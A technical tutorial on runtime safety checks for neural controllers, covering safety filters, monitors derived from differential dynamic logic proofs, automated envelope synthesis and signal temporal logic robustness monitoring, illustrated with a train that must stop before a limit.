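# Runtime safety checks for neural controllers: monitors from hybrid-system proofs, temporal-logic monitoring, reinforcement-learning shields and Simplex switching

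## Checking a controller's actions while it runs

A runtime safety check is a program that examines the commands of a machine's controller while the machine operates, and flags or replaces those that could lead to harm. Engineers can add one to any controller, but it matters most for neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numerical parameters fitted to data, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters what it will output in a situation it has not met before.

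The machine and its controller form a loop. Sensors measure position, speed and so on, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (motors, brakes, a steering rack) carry it out. The physical system, which control engineers call the plant, responds, and the sensors measure the result. Here the plant also includes the surroundings, so a train's plant includes the slope of the track and anything on it.

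A digital controller issues a command, and the actuators hold it until the next one arrives, at most T seconds later. During this interval, called the control cycle, the plant keeps moving without correction, so each command must be safe for the whole cycle, including the part the controller has not yet measured.

### What testing leaves open

Running a neural controller many times and counting the accidents can miss failures. ACAS Xu, for example, advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision, and its designers compressed a very large lookup table of advice into 45 small neural networks. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the states in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other and computes backwards which earlier states lead there. Even assuming perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight and instant obedience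 to the advice, the search found real failures, usually in under a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back in.

They then searched for such cases by random simulation, in batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions. With the altitudes still converging, a hundred batches contained seven in total. At least 93 of those hundred batches therefore contained no near-collisions, even though the system was known to have failures.

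Smaller samples give even weaker evidence of safety. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, ran a learned controller for a simulated car 1,000 times without one unsafe run. They then computed a set guaranteed to contain every state the car could reach, and found a possible violation after three time steps. Such a set is always somewhat too large, so the violation may not be real. The thousand clean runs can't settle whether it is, because a controller that fails in 0.3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of completing a thousand runs without a failure.

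That arithmetic also assumes that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026), a simulated race car trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners crashed in 45 of 60 laps on tracks with sharper corners, some of them to the right. Its output gave no warning, because a network produces a steering command in the same way whether or not the corner resembles anything in its training data. For the same reason, it is hard to establish that a repair has removed a failure. After some of its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, Waymo updated their software and recalled 3,067 of them, but *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reported that violations continued. The parallel is loose, since a robotaxi's software is much more than one network.

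For small systems, researchers can prove a neural controller safe before anyone uses it. Bak and Tran proved a version of the aircraft system with rounded inputs safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof did not extend to lower speeds, because the system was not safe there. A controller that keeps learning is harder to prove safe, because it keeps changing. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to observe the learner as it runs and correct its choices where necessary. A runtime check only has to establish that one proposed command is acceptable in the machine's current state, which is a much smaller claim than a proof about the network has to establish.

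### A train that must stop

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a claim with a train. The train is at position x with speed v, and it must stop before a point e, the end of the track the scheduler has cleared for it. Its driver, human or neural, can either accelerate at A or brake at B. The next decision comes at most T seconds later. Let A and B both be 2 m/s², T be 1 s and e be 100 m.

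Braking from speed v takes v/B seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the train needs v²/2B metres to stop. At x = 60 m and v = 10 m/s that is 25 m. The train can still stop at 85 m, with 15 m to spare. What happens next depends on a single command:

| Command at 60 m and 10 m/s | Position after 1 s | Speed after 1 s | Distance needed to stop | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 69 m | 8 m/s | 16 m | 85 m |
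| Accelerate | 71 m | 12 m/s | 36 m | 107 m |

After the second of acceleration the train is 29 m short of the limit and has broken no rule. It is also certain to overrun. Full braking from there carries it past 100 m at about 5.3 m/s, some 4.4 seconds after the bad command, and it comes to rest 7 m too far. The moment at which braking stopped being enough came much earlier, 0.7 seconds into the cycle, before the controller had even had its next chance to decide. *Human-AI Safety*, a 2024 paper on *Human-AI Safety* (2024)

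, treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control: an action that violates nothing now can make a later failure unavoidable.

A check can detect the overrun, predict it or prevent it. A check that detects it compares x with 100 m and raises an alarm when the train passes that point, which helps an accident investigation but is too late to protect the passengers. A check that predicts it works out, before the command takes effect, that the train would need 107 m to stop. A check that prevents it makes the same prediction and then brakes instead of carrying out the command. Könighofer and colleagues note that most runtime verification looks only at the trace, the record of what has happened so far, and that enforcement built on traces steps in only when the trace is about to break the requirement. For the train, that is several seconds too late to brake.

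So the quantity to check is the place where the train would stop if it braked now, and the condition is

x + v²/2B ≤ e.

Feng and colleagues use this condition as the train's invariant, meaning that it holds at the start, stays true after every control cycle and implies safety. It holds at the start because the stopping point is 60 + 25 = 85 m, which is 15 m short of e. It implies safety because v²/2B is never negative, so x cannot exceed e while the condition holds. Whether it stays true after a cycle depends on the command. Braking leaves the stopping point where it is, because the stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance the train covers. Accelerating for a full cycle moves the stopping point forward by (1 + A/B)(vT + AT²/2), which with these numbers is 2(v + 1) metres. At 10 m/s that is 22 m, more than the 15 m available.

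The check therefore has to evaluate the invariant for the state that the proposed command would produce at the end of the cycle. Checking only the current state is not enough, because the invariant holds at 60 m but fails after one permitted acceleration.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention

In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed a wide range of methods that keep robots and vehicles safe by correcting their commands, and found the same three parts in all of them. A monitor checks whether the proposed command is safe. A fallback is a control strategy that can keep the machine safe from then on. An intervention rule determines what the actuators receive when the monitor rejects a command. For the train, the monitor subtracts the predicted stopping point from 100 m, the fallback is to brake, and the rule replaces acceleration with braking whenever the result is negative.

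They define a monitor so that it may return a non-negative number only if the machine is not in a failure state now and the command leads, under every disturbance the model allows, to a state from which the fallback avoids failure forever. They also require that wherever the fallback itself passes the monitor, whatever the intervention rule sends to the actuators passes too. From these two conditions they conclude that a machine starting in a state where the fallback passes stays safe for all time, whatever commands its main controller proposes. The scheme suits neural networks because the theorem holds without any assumptions about the network, so it applies even if the network is badly trained.

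Each approved command leaves the fallback available, so at least one command is acceptable at the next decision. Borquez and Fisac point out that this step assumes a state reached by an approved command will itself pass the check under the fallback. A cautious monitor could fail to recognise a safe state, and the filter would then have no approved command to send. The train avoids this problem because braking does not change its stopping point, so if the monitor approved the last command, it will approve braking now.

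Suppose the network driving the train always outputs "accelerate". At 60 m and 10 m/s, the check overrides it and brakes, which brings the train to 69 m and 8 m/s. Accelerating there would put the stopping point at 103 m, so the check brakes again. At 76 m and 6 m/s, accelerating would put the stopping point at 99 m, so the check allows it. The check then rejects every later acceleration, and the train stops at 99 m.

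The ride would be unpleasant, which is a known drawback of switching between two controllers. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the abrupt back-and-forth that occurs when a controller keeps pushing the system towards the edge of the safe region. It also describes the usual alternative, which is to compute the safe command closest to the proposed one. That gives smoother corrections but requires a range of commands to choose from, and this train has only two.

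The guarantee holds only if the next decision comes on time and the brakes work as well as the check assumes. The acceleration at 76 m was safe because the next decision came within a second. If it had come after 1.5 seconds, the train would have stopped at 107.5 m. If wet rails cut the braking deceleration B to 1 m/s², a train at 60 m and 10 m/s needs 50 m to stop and overruns by 10 m, although the check calculated a stop at 85 m. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat every safety guarantee as holding only within a set of operating conditions.

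### How much a check permits

A train that never leaves the station satisfies the safety condition x ≤ e, but the hard part is to keep the train safe while letting the controller do its job. Permissiveness is how much of the truly safe behaviour a check allows. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares filters by the set of states in which each one leaves the controller's command unchanged. The larger the set, the less the filter interferes.

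For the train, x + v²/2B ≤ e describes exactly the states from which it can stop in time, because nothing stops it sooner than full braking. Hsu and colleagues call such a set the maximal safe set, and a filter that overrides only the commands that would take the system out of it is the least restrictive possible. This set is too hard to compute for most machines. The general method Hsu and colleagues review needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits it to systems with at most about six continuous ones. Practical filters therefore use a smaller safe set, often one that depends on a particular fallback.

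The choice of fallback determines how much freedom the controller has. If the train's emergency brake is a gentler 1 m/s², for the comfort of standing passengers, the check allows at most 8.9 m/s at the 60 m mark, compared with 12.6 m/s with the full brake. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of excess caution, because these filters test whether the fallback would succeed and may override a controller that would have stayed safe by itself.

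A more cautious safety filter can prevent crashes when its model is wrong. In Borquez and Fisac's races, no filtered car crashed when the track had the grip the filter assumed, and the more permissive of two fixed settings was about a second faster per lap. When they reduced the grip without adjusting the filter, cars crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one.

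### Four ways to build the check

ModelPlex derives its monitors from proofs in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proofs are about a control envelope, the set of all actions proved safe in each state. Signal temporal logic is a language for requirements with time limits, such as "speed drops below 5 within 8 seconds". Its monitors measure by how much a signal meets or misses a requirement, but they don't include a fallback. Shields, developed for agents that learn by trial and reward, block or replace any action that would take the system out of the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The Simplex architecture switches from the unverified controller to a verified baseline controller when safety is at risk.

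## Monitors derived from differential dynamic logic proofs

The train's stopping condition rests on a few lines of school algebra, and a mistake there would carry over into the check. Differential dynamic logic (dL) can rule out such mistakes. An engineer expresses the train, its controller and the claim that the train never passes e in one formula, and a theorem prover checks a proof of it step by step. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) then derives a second formula from the proved model. This formula is short enough for the train's computer to evaluate before every command.

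### Programs that include motion

dL describes a machine by a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary instructions with stretches of physical motion. The building blocks are these:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| a := θ | sets a to the value of θ |
| a := ∗ | sets a to any real number |
| ?F | goes on if F is true, otherwise discards the run |
| {x′ = θ & H} | lets x change at rate θ for any length of time, as long as H stays true |
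| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α∗ | repeats α any number of times, including none |

The program does not fix how long the motion lasts, which branch it takes or how often it repeats, so it has many possible runs from the same starting state. dL has two operators, called modalities, for describing these runs. The formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state, and ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one.

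If a train's speed v is 10 m/s and α is braking at 2 m/s² for at most one second, then [α](v ≥ 8) is true because no run takes the speed below 8 m/s. The formula [α](v = 8) is false because a run may end after half a second, at 9 m/s. The formula ⟨α⟩(v = 8) is true because the run that lasts the full second reaches 8 m/s.

A run that fails a test is discarded, so a controller whose tests always fail never moves the train and is provably safe in dL. This matters later, when software rather than a person writes the tests.

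### The train as a formula

The train from the previous section needs four ingredients:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Init | A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, v ≥ 0 and x + v²/2B ≤ e |
| Ctrl | (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A) ∪ (a := −B) |
| Plant | t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T} |
| Safe | x ≤ e |

The claim to prove is

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)∗] Safe.

The formula means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, it will not have passed e after any possible sequence of control cycles. The controller may brake at any time, but it may accelerate only if the test in front of a := A, called the guard, succeeds. The long expression in the guard is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for a full cycle and then braked. The plant moves the train according to the chosen acceleration. Its clock t ends each cycle after at most T seconds, and the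 controller then chooses again. The condition v ≥ 0 prevents braking from moving the train backwards.

Ctrl is a control envelope, a program that lists the acceptable actions in each state without choosing among them. Where both accelerating and braking are allowed, the controller can do either. Any driver or neural network stays inside the envelope if it accelerates only where the guard holds. According to *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023), which uses nearly the same train, the main advantage is that a single proof covers many controllers, including industrial ones too complicated to verify directly. The proof also leaves A, B, T and e as symbols, so it holds for a tram as well as a freight train.

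The proof is an induction over control cycles, with x + v²/2B ≤ e and v ≥ 0 as the invariant. Init contains the invariant, and the invariant implies Safe, so the work lies in showing that one cycle preserves it. A rule of dL turns "every run of a choice" into "every run of the left branch and every run of the right branch". Another replaces the differential equation by its solution, x + vt + at²/2 for the position and v + at for the speed. What remains is arithmetic. For every t from 0 to T at which the speed is not negative, the proof needs

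x + vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2B ≤ e.

With a = −B, all the terms containing t cancel and the left side is x + v²/2B, which the invariant bounds. With a = A, the left side grows with t, so it is largest at t = T, where the inequality becomes the guard. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Mitsch and Platzer use, checks such goals by quantifier elimination, a decision procedure for real arithmetic.

### Checking the safety condition comes too late

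The proof is about Ctrl and Plant, but the real train has some other controller and real wheels. Platzer's lecture slides *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* consider which parts of the formula a monitor can usefully check. The train can test the starting conditions before it departs, and refuse to depart if they fail. It can compare each control decision with Ctrl and override any that don't comply. Since there is no source code for the physics, a monitor can only check Plant by comparing it with the observed motion. Monitoring Safe only detects an overrun once it has happened.

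The invariant does not necessarily give earlier warning, as Mitsch and Platzer show with a water tank. A controller sets the flow f into the tank, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and the level x changes at rate f. The level must not rise above m, and the controller decides at least every ε seconds. Their envelope allows any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, the flow that would bring the level to m in ε seconds.

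The safety condition and the invariant are both 0 ≤ x ≤ m. Suppose the level x is 0.2 below the maximum m and decisions come every 2 seconds. The envelope limits the inflow to 0.1, but a faulty controller outputs 0.5. The tank overflows 0.4 seconds later, even though both conditions held when the controller chose that inflow. Only a check on the chosen inflow catches the mistake in time.

For the train, the invariant fails before the safety condition does, but only after the unsafe acceleration has begun, when it is too late for braking to help.

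### Can the model get from this state to that one?

ModelPlex therefore looks at pairs of states, one before and one after, and checks whether the model could have produced the change. Write x, v, a and t for the old values and x⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the new ones. The question becomes the dL formula

⟨(Ctrl; Plant)∗⟩(x = x⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺ and t = t⁺),

which is true if at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones. If it holds for every consecutive pair of states on a journey, the whole journey is a run of the model. The safety proof covers all runs, so it covers this one. The train thus needs both modalities: "all runs" for the proof made in advance, "some run" for the comparison made on the way.

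An on-board computer can't evaluate that formula directly, because it would have to search through loops, choices and differential equations between one command and the next. ModelPlex does this search beforehand by trying to prove the formula with x⁺ and the other variables left as symbols. The proof can't be completed, since not every pair of states fits the model, but each step replaces part of the program with arithmetic. Once no program is left, the arithmetic that the prover could not settle becomes the monitor, which the on-board computer evaluates with actual values as the train drives.

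Only the acceleration matters when checking a command, because the train's controller sets nothing else. In the derivation below, G stands for the guard on accelerating.

1. Remove the loop. If one pass through the program can reach the new state, then so can "any number of passes", so it is enough to establish ⟨Ctrl; Plant⟩(a = a⁺).
2. Remove the motion. A differential equation may run for zero seconds if its side conditions hold at the start. The clock has just been reset, so only v ≥ 0 is left to require: ⟨Ctrl⟩(a = a⁺ and v ≥ 0).
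3. Split the choice. A run through one branch or the other is enough, so the formula becomes ⟨?G; a := A⟩(a = a⁺ and v ≥ 0) or ⟨a := −B⟩(a = a⁺ and v ≥ 0).
4. Turn the test into a condition. The left half becomes G and ⟨a := A⟩(a = a⁺ and v ≥ 0).
5. Carry out the assignments by putting A, or −B, in place of a.

What remains is the train's controller monitor:

v ≥ 0 and ((a⁺ = A and x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e) or a⁺ = −B).

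In steps 1 and 2, the new formula implies the old one, but the old one may be true where the new one is false. The monitor can therefore reject something the model allows, but it never accepts something the model forbids.

At x = 60 m and v = 10 m/s, the monitor rejects a request to accelerate because the train would stop at 107 m, as found earlier. Accelerating at that speed needs 10 + 1 + 36 = 47 m of clear track, so the monitor accepts it only up to x = 53 m. From there the train reaches 64 m at 12 m/s and needs exactly the remaining 36 m to stop. The monitor accepts a request to brake at any position.

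The monitor also rejects some harmless requests. Coasting (a⁺ = 0) fails even at the start of the track, because the envelope allows only two accelerations and neither is zero.

### Model, controller and prediction monitors

The controller monitor tests a command against Ctrl and takes the physics on trust. The model monitor tests the physics as well. Its derivation keeps the differential equation and replaces it by its solution, and the reading t⁺ of the clock settles how long the motion lasted. For the train, it consists of the controller monitor together with

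x⁺ = x + vt⁺ + a⁺t⁺²/2, v⁺ = v + a⁺t⁺, v⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T.

Suppose the train brakes at 60 m and 10 m/s. If the sensors read 69 m and 8 m/s one second later, the monitor is satisfied. If wet rails have halved the braking, the sensors read 69.5 m and 9 m/s, both equations fail, and the monitor detects after one cycle that the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed.

Mitsch and Platzer point out two mistakes that are easy to make when writing such a formula by hand. One is to require t⁺ = 0 because of the reset t := 0, although the clock keeps running afterwards. The other is to forget that a side condition of the motion, such as v ≥ 0, has to hold at the beginning as well as at the end. Deriving the formula with the proof rules avoids both mistakes.

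Model monitors also raise alarms about real behavior that the model leaves out. In this Plant, a train cannot stand still with its brakes on for any positive time, because v′ = −2 would make its speed negative at once. This doesn't affect the safety proof, but the model monitor would raise an alarm about every parked train. The same happens with Mitsch and Platzer's water tank when it is empty and its controller commands outflow. Using the train's model monitor requires adding standstill to the Plant and proving the formula again. Real measurements also never match the model's equations exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer write sensor error, clock drift and disturbances into the model before deriving the monitor.

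By the time the model monitor notices a deviation, the deviation has happened. The prediction monitor looks one cycle ahead instead. It accepts a command only if the envelope allows it and the invariant would survive the whole next cycle under every motion within a stated distance of the model:

⟨Ctrl⟩(a = a⁺ and v ≥ 0 and [Plant with deviation up to δ] invariant).

If the true acceleration can differ from the commanded one by up to 0.2 m/s², a request to accelerate can produce as much as 2.2 m/s². In that worst case, a train at 53 m moving at 10 m/s reaches 64.1 m and 12.2 m/s, and its stopping point is 101.3 m. The controller monitor accepts acceleration at 53 m, but the prediction monitor rejects it and, at this speed, would accept it only up to about 51.7 m.

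Mitsch and Platzer simulated the water tank with a controller monitor and a model monitor, a maximum level of 1 and a decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds the tank received an extra inflow of 0.05 per second that no command had caused. The controller monitor could not detect this because the commands were fine. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the tank still had enough room for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

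### What the proof catches

A neural network rarely outputs one of two accelerations. It outputs a number, say −0.7 m/s², and the envelope should accept any u between −B and A that is safe. The tempting way to get there is to copy the guard and write u wherever it has A:

x + vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/2B ≤ e.

The formula is correct for positive u but wrong for gentle braking at low speed. For example, at v = 0.5 m/s and u = −1 m/s², it gives a stopping distance of 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25/4 = 0.0625 m, but the train actually stops after half a second, having covered 0.125 m. If the train starts at 99.9 m, the formula gives a stopping point of 99.9625 m, so the monitor accepts the command, and the train comes to rest at 100.025 m.

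The substitution fails because the formula is valid only if the motion lasts the full second. The formula gives a train that stops after half a second, rolls back to where it started and is moving backwards at 0.5 m/s after one second. Squaring the velocity then removes the minus sign.

Testing would probably miss this, because it happens only when a slow train within centimetres of the limit receives a mild braking command. If the train starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, it can overrun the limit by at most BT²/32 in one such cycle, which is about 6 cm here. With a four-second cycle, the maximum would be one metre.

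A proof attempt exposes the error immediately. The arithmetic goal covers every t up to T at which the speed is still non-negative, including t = 0.5, when the distance is 0.125 m. The guard bounds the distance formula only at t = 1, after the train has stopped, so it does not imply the goal and the prover cannot finish. The failed goal also shows that the guard needs a second case. If v + uT ≥ 0, the copied guard is correct. Otherwise the train stops within the cycle, and the condition has to be x + v²/(−2u) ≤ e.

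Another option is to forbid commands that would stop the vehicle before the next decision. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proves a dL model of the steering and speed controller in Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving cars. The model's guard on acceleration includes the condition v + aT ≥ 0, which excludes these commands. This condition alone would be too strict for the train. At 0.5 m/s it would rule out braking harder than 0.5 m/s², and close to the limit it would leave no acceptable command. The envelope would still need full braking as a separate branch without a guard.

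### Size, speed and effort in 2016

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for models that earlier projects had proved safe: adaptive cruise control, speed limit control on motorways, the European Train Control System and a ground robot that avoids obstacles. The table gives the controller monitors they obtained with KeYmaera X, which was then new, on an ordinary computer of the time.

| Model | Steps in the safety proof | Operators in the controller monitor | Time to derive the monitor |
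|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Speed limit | 410 | 163 | 2.1 s |
| Ground robot | 3,350 | 108 | 23.4 s |

An operator here is a single plus, comparison or "and". Evaluating a monitor on concrete numbers takes time proportional to its length, so 163 operators are a small load even for a modest on-board processor. Rounding could turn a false comparison into a true one, so Mitsch and Platzer evaluate each quantity as an interval that is sure to contain the true value, which makes the monitor slightly stricter. Translating the formula into machine code without error is a separate problem.

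The older prover, KeYmaera 3, did much worse because it split the proof into branches that repeated nearly the same conditions. Its controller monitor for the speed limit had 2,452 operators, and its model monitor for the same system had 19,850. An unverified outside program then simplified the formulas, so the prover had to recheck the result, which took more than 1,000 seconds for cruise control and the robot. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place on a single branch and needs no recheck. In 2016 it could not yet derive prediction monitors, and Mitsch and Platzer reported no KeYmaera X monitor for the train control system, for which KeYmaera 3's monitor had 153 operators.

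None of these runs in KeYmaera X needed a manual step. The human effort had already gone into finding a safe envelope and then into the safety proofs. Kabra and colleagues write that engineers are good at listing the possible actions and writing down the physics, but that most first designs are wrong and finding the exact conditions for each action takes insight.

### Letting software write the envelope

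CESAR, a program built by Kabra and colleagues, automates that part. The engineer writes the train model with blanks for the invariant and the guards, and CESAR fills them in. The completed formula must be provable, and at least one guard must hold in every state that satisfies the invariant. The second requirement excludes envelopes that are safe only because they never permit any action.

CESAR treats the problem as a game. The controller chooses the actions, its opponent chooses how long each cycle lasts and how many there are, and the controller loses if the train passes e. The best possible invariant is the set of states from which the controller can win forever. That set is hard to compute because the game may go on without end, so CESAR first makes the game harder for the controller: it may pick one action and must then stick to it. For the train the useful choice is braking. Many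 braking cycles in a row amount to one long braking, the loop disappears, and solving the motion gives

e − x > v²/2B,

the invariant of the previous section with a strict inequality. The guard on accelerating is then whatever makes one cycle of acceleration end inside this set, and the calculation returns the long expression in Ctrl.

Restricting the controller can only lose safe states, so the result is always sound but may be too cautious. CESAR then allows the controller one change of action, then two, and checks whether the invariant grows. One of its test problems is a power station that must meet a delivery quota without delivering more than it has produced. This problem needs two changes, because the station may have to charge, deliver and then charge again. To test whether the invariant is the largest possible, CESAR computes the states from which the opponent can force a failure.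 If these states and the invariant together cover everything, no larger invariant exists. For the train, this check succeeds because nothing stops it sooner than full braking.

The train problem took 14 seconds to solve, plus 9 seconds for KeYmaera X to check the answer, and all eight test problems took less than a minute each to solve. Six of the eight envelopes are provably the best possible, although Kabra and colleagues did those optimality tests by hand. The other two involve motion whose equations have no convenient solution. The bottleneck is quantifier elimination, whose running time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. Simplifying at every intermediate step cut the solving time for one problem from more than 20 minutes to 26 seconds.

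CESAR accepts only one template, a controller that runs at least every T seconds. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and handles games of almost any shape. In one example, a train's controller has no fixed cycle and chooses when to act, so the model has to prevent it from winning by acting infinitely often so that time never advances. In another, a car follows one that may brake at any moment. The new program solved five such problems in 21 to 233 seconds, while CESAR could solve none of them. On CESAR's own test problems, the two were about equally fast. The more general program did worse than a specialised tool, NYCS, on 25 quadcopter obstacle courses. It found envelopes for 17 and ran out of time on the other 8, while NYCS solved them all. However, NYCS needs concrete numbers where the newer program works with symbols.

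Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) avoid quantifier elimination in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*. A fast numerical program computes the envelope as a zonotope, a many-sided shape that a computer can stretch and shift quickly. Such programs round their numbers and their code is unverified, so the result alone is not a proof. Most of the certification consists of showing that one zonotope lies inside another. Numerical code finds a matrix that witnesses this, with a small margin for rounding, and KeYmaera X only has to check the matrix. Hellwig and colleagues tested the method on a point mass pushed by a bounded force and on a model of a jet engine. In both cases they confirmed the last containment by looking at a plot, which left a gap in the proof that their own theorem could close.

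When the equations have no simple solution, somebody still has to find the proof, and language models can now help. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, by Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs until the proof succeeds or gets stuck. If it gets stuck, GPT-5 summarises what went wrong and proposes another script. A bad script wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because the prover accepts only valid steps. Kabra and colleagues tested the system on five hard problems, including a train with air brakes and speed-dependent resistance. KeYmaera X's own automation proved none of them. GPT-5 proved two when given a full record of its failed attempts, and all five when given the summaries, within eight runs and 24 dollars of model calls per problem. One of the five, the cooling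 system of a nuclear power plant, had taken a human expert three days. When the system had to find the envelope as well as the proof, it succeeded on four.

People still have to choose the model, as Ishii did for Autoware. The obvious model of a car contains sines and cosines, which KeYmaera X handles badly. Ishii therefore adapted an existing model of a ground robot that measures everything from the vehicle's own position, which removes the sines and cosines. The model allows any curvature and acceleration that pass a guard, instead of representing Autoware's actual control laws. Ishii then proved the model safe, changed Autoware's controller to log the quantities in the guard, and wrote a script that checks each part of the guard against recorded drives in two simulators. The vehicle reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s. The script runs after the drive, so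 it measures how well the software fits the model but does not yet stop a bad command.

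## Monitoring signal temporal logic requirements

Ishii's script goes through the record of a drive and checks one formula at each moment. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a general language for such checks, and it can also express requirements that something happen before a deadline or last for a certain time. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced the language. An STL monitor requires a formula and the measured values, but no differential equations or proof.

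### Formulas with deadlines

A signal gives a value for every moment, such as the train's position x and speed v. The simplest formula, a predicate, compares a function of the signal with zero. For example, x ≤ 100 is a predicate because it means 100 − x ≥ 0. Larger formulas combine smaller ones, here written φ and ψ:

| Formula | True at time t if |
|---|---|
| not φ | φ is false at t |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t |
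| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ becomes true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true up to then |

"P implies Q" is short for "not P, or Q". An operator without a time window covers the whole rest of the signal.

Operators can nest. Suppose the train passes warning signals, and w is true at the moment it passes one. The requirement that the train slow down to 5 m/s within 8 seconds of every warning is

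always (w implies eventually[0,8] v ≤ 5).

In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give an example with one more layer of nested temporal operators. After a trigger, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. In STL this is an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

### Robustness

The yes/no meaning gives the same verdict for a train that stops one metre before the limit and one that stops forty metres before it. For a closely related logic, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed replacing the verdict with a number called robustness. It measures how far the signal is from violating the formula, or by how much it violates the formula. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, similarly gave STL formulas a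 real-valued meaning.

A predicate f(x) ≥ 0 has robustness f(x), so x ≤ 100 has robustness 100 − x. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "φ until ψ", the monitor computes a value for each moment in the window, which is the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it. The robustness is the largest of these values.

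The signal satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. Authors differ on how to interpret a result of zero, which *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats as inconclusive.

If the train at 60 m and 10 m/s brakes at once, it stops at 85 m, and "always x ≤ 100" has robustness 15. Any journey whose position always differs from this one's by less than 15 m also satisfies the formula. With the safety filter restraining the network that always asks to accelerate, the train stopped at 99 m, which gives robustness 1. Both journeys are safe, but the second leaves much less margin for a faulty brake or an inaccurate sensor.

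The robustness value reflects only the worst moment, so a train that comes within a metre of the limit once gets the same value as one that does so at every station.

### Verdicts on an unfinished journey

An onboard monitor has to evaluate formulas before the journey is over. When a warning arrives, the formula about the next 8 seconds can't have a final verdict yet, because some continuations of the journey satisfy it and others don't. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) therefore compute an interval from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation could give. The formula is certain to be satisfied if the whole interval is positive, and certain to be violated if the whole interval is negative. Otherwise, the monitor can't give a final verdict yet.

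For moments that lie ahead, the calculation uses the lowest and highest values the predicate can ever take. If the train's speed is always between 0 and 40 m/s, 5 − v lies between −35 and +5. Suppose the warning comes at 10 m/s, far from the end of the track, and the network accelerates for three seconds before it brakes:

| Seconds after the warning | Speed | Robustness interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m/s | −5 to +5 |
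| 3 | 16 m/s | −5 to +5 |
| 7 | 8 m/s | −3 to +5 |
| 8 | 6 m/s | −1 |

The lower end is the best margin so far, since later values can only raise a maximum. The upper end stays at +5 until the deadline because the formula allows the train to stop instantly at the last moment. But the train brakes at 2 m/s², so it could no longer meet the deadline once it had accelerated for more than 2.75 seconds. The monitor reaches its verdict more than five seconds later. If the network had braked a second earlier, the speed would have fallen below 5 m/s after 6.5 seconds and the interval would have turned positive then, before the deadline.

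A small processor can do the arithmetic. For "always x ≤ 100", the monitor stores one number, the smallest margin so far. For a formula with a time window, it keeps only the samples that could still be the largest or smallest in some window. If a margin of 2 is followed by a margin of 3, an "eventually" monitor can delete the 2, because the 3 is larger and stays in the window longer. Deshmukh and colleagues also show that several kinds of formula without deadlines, including "always (φ or eventually ψ)", need only a fixed amount of memory.

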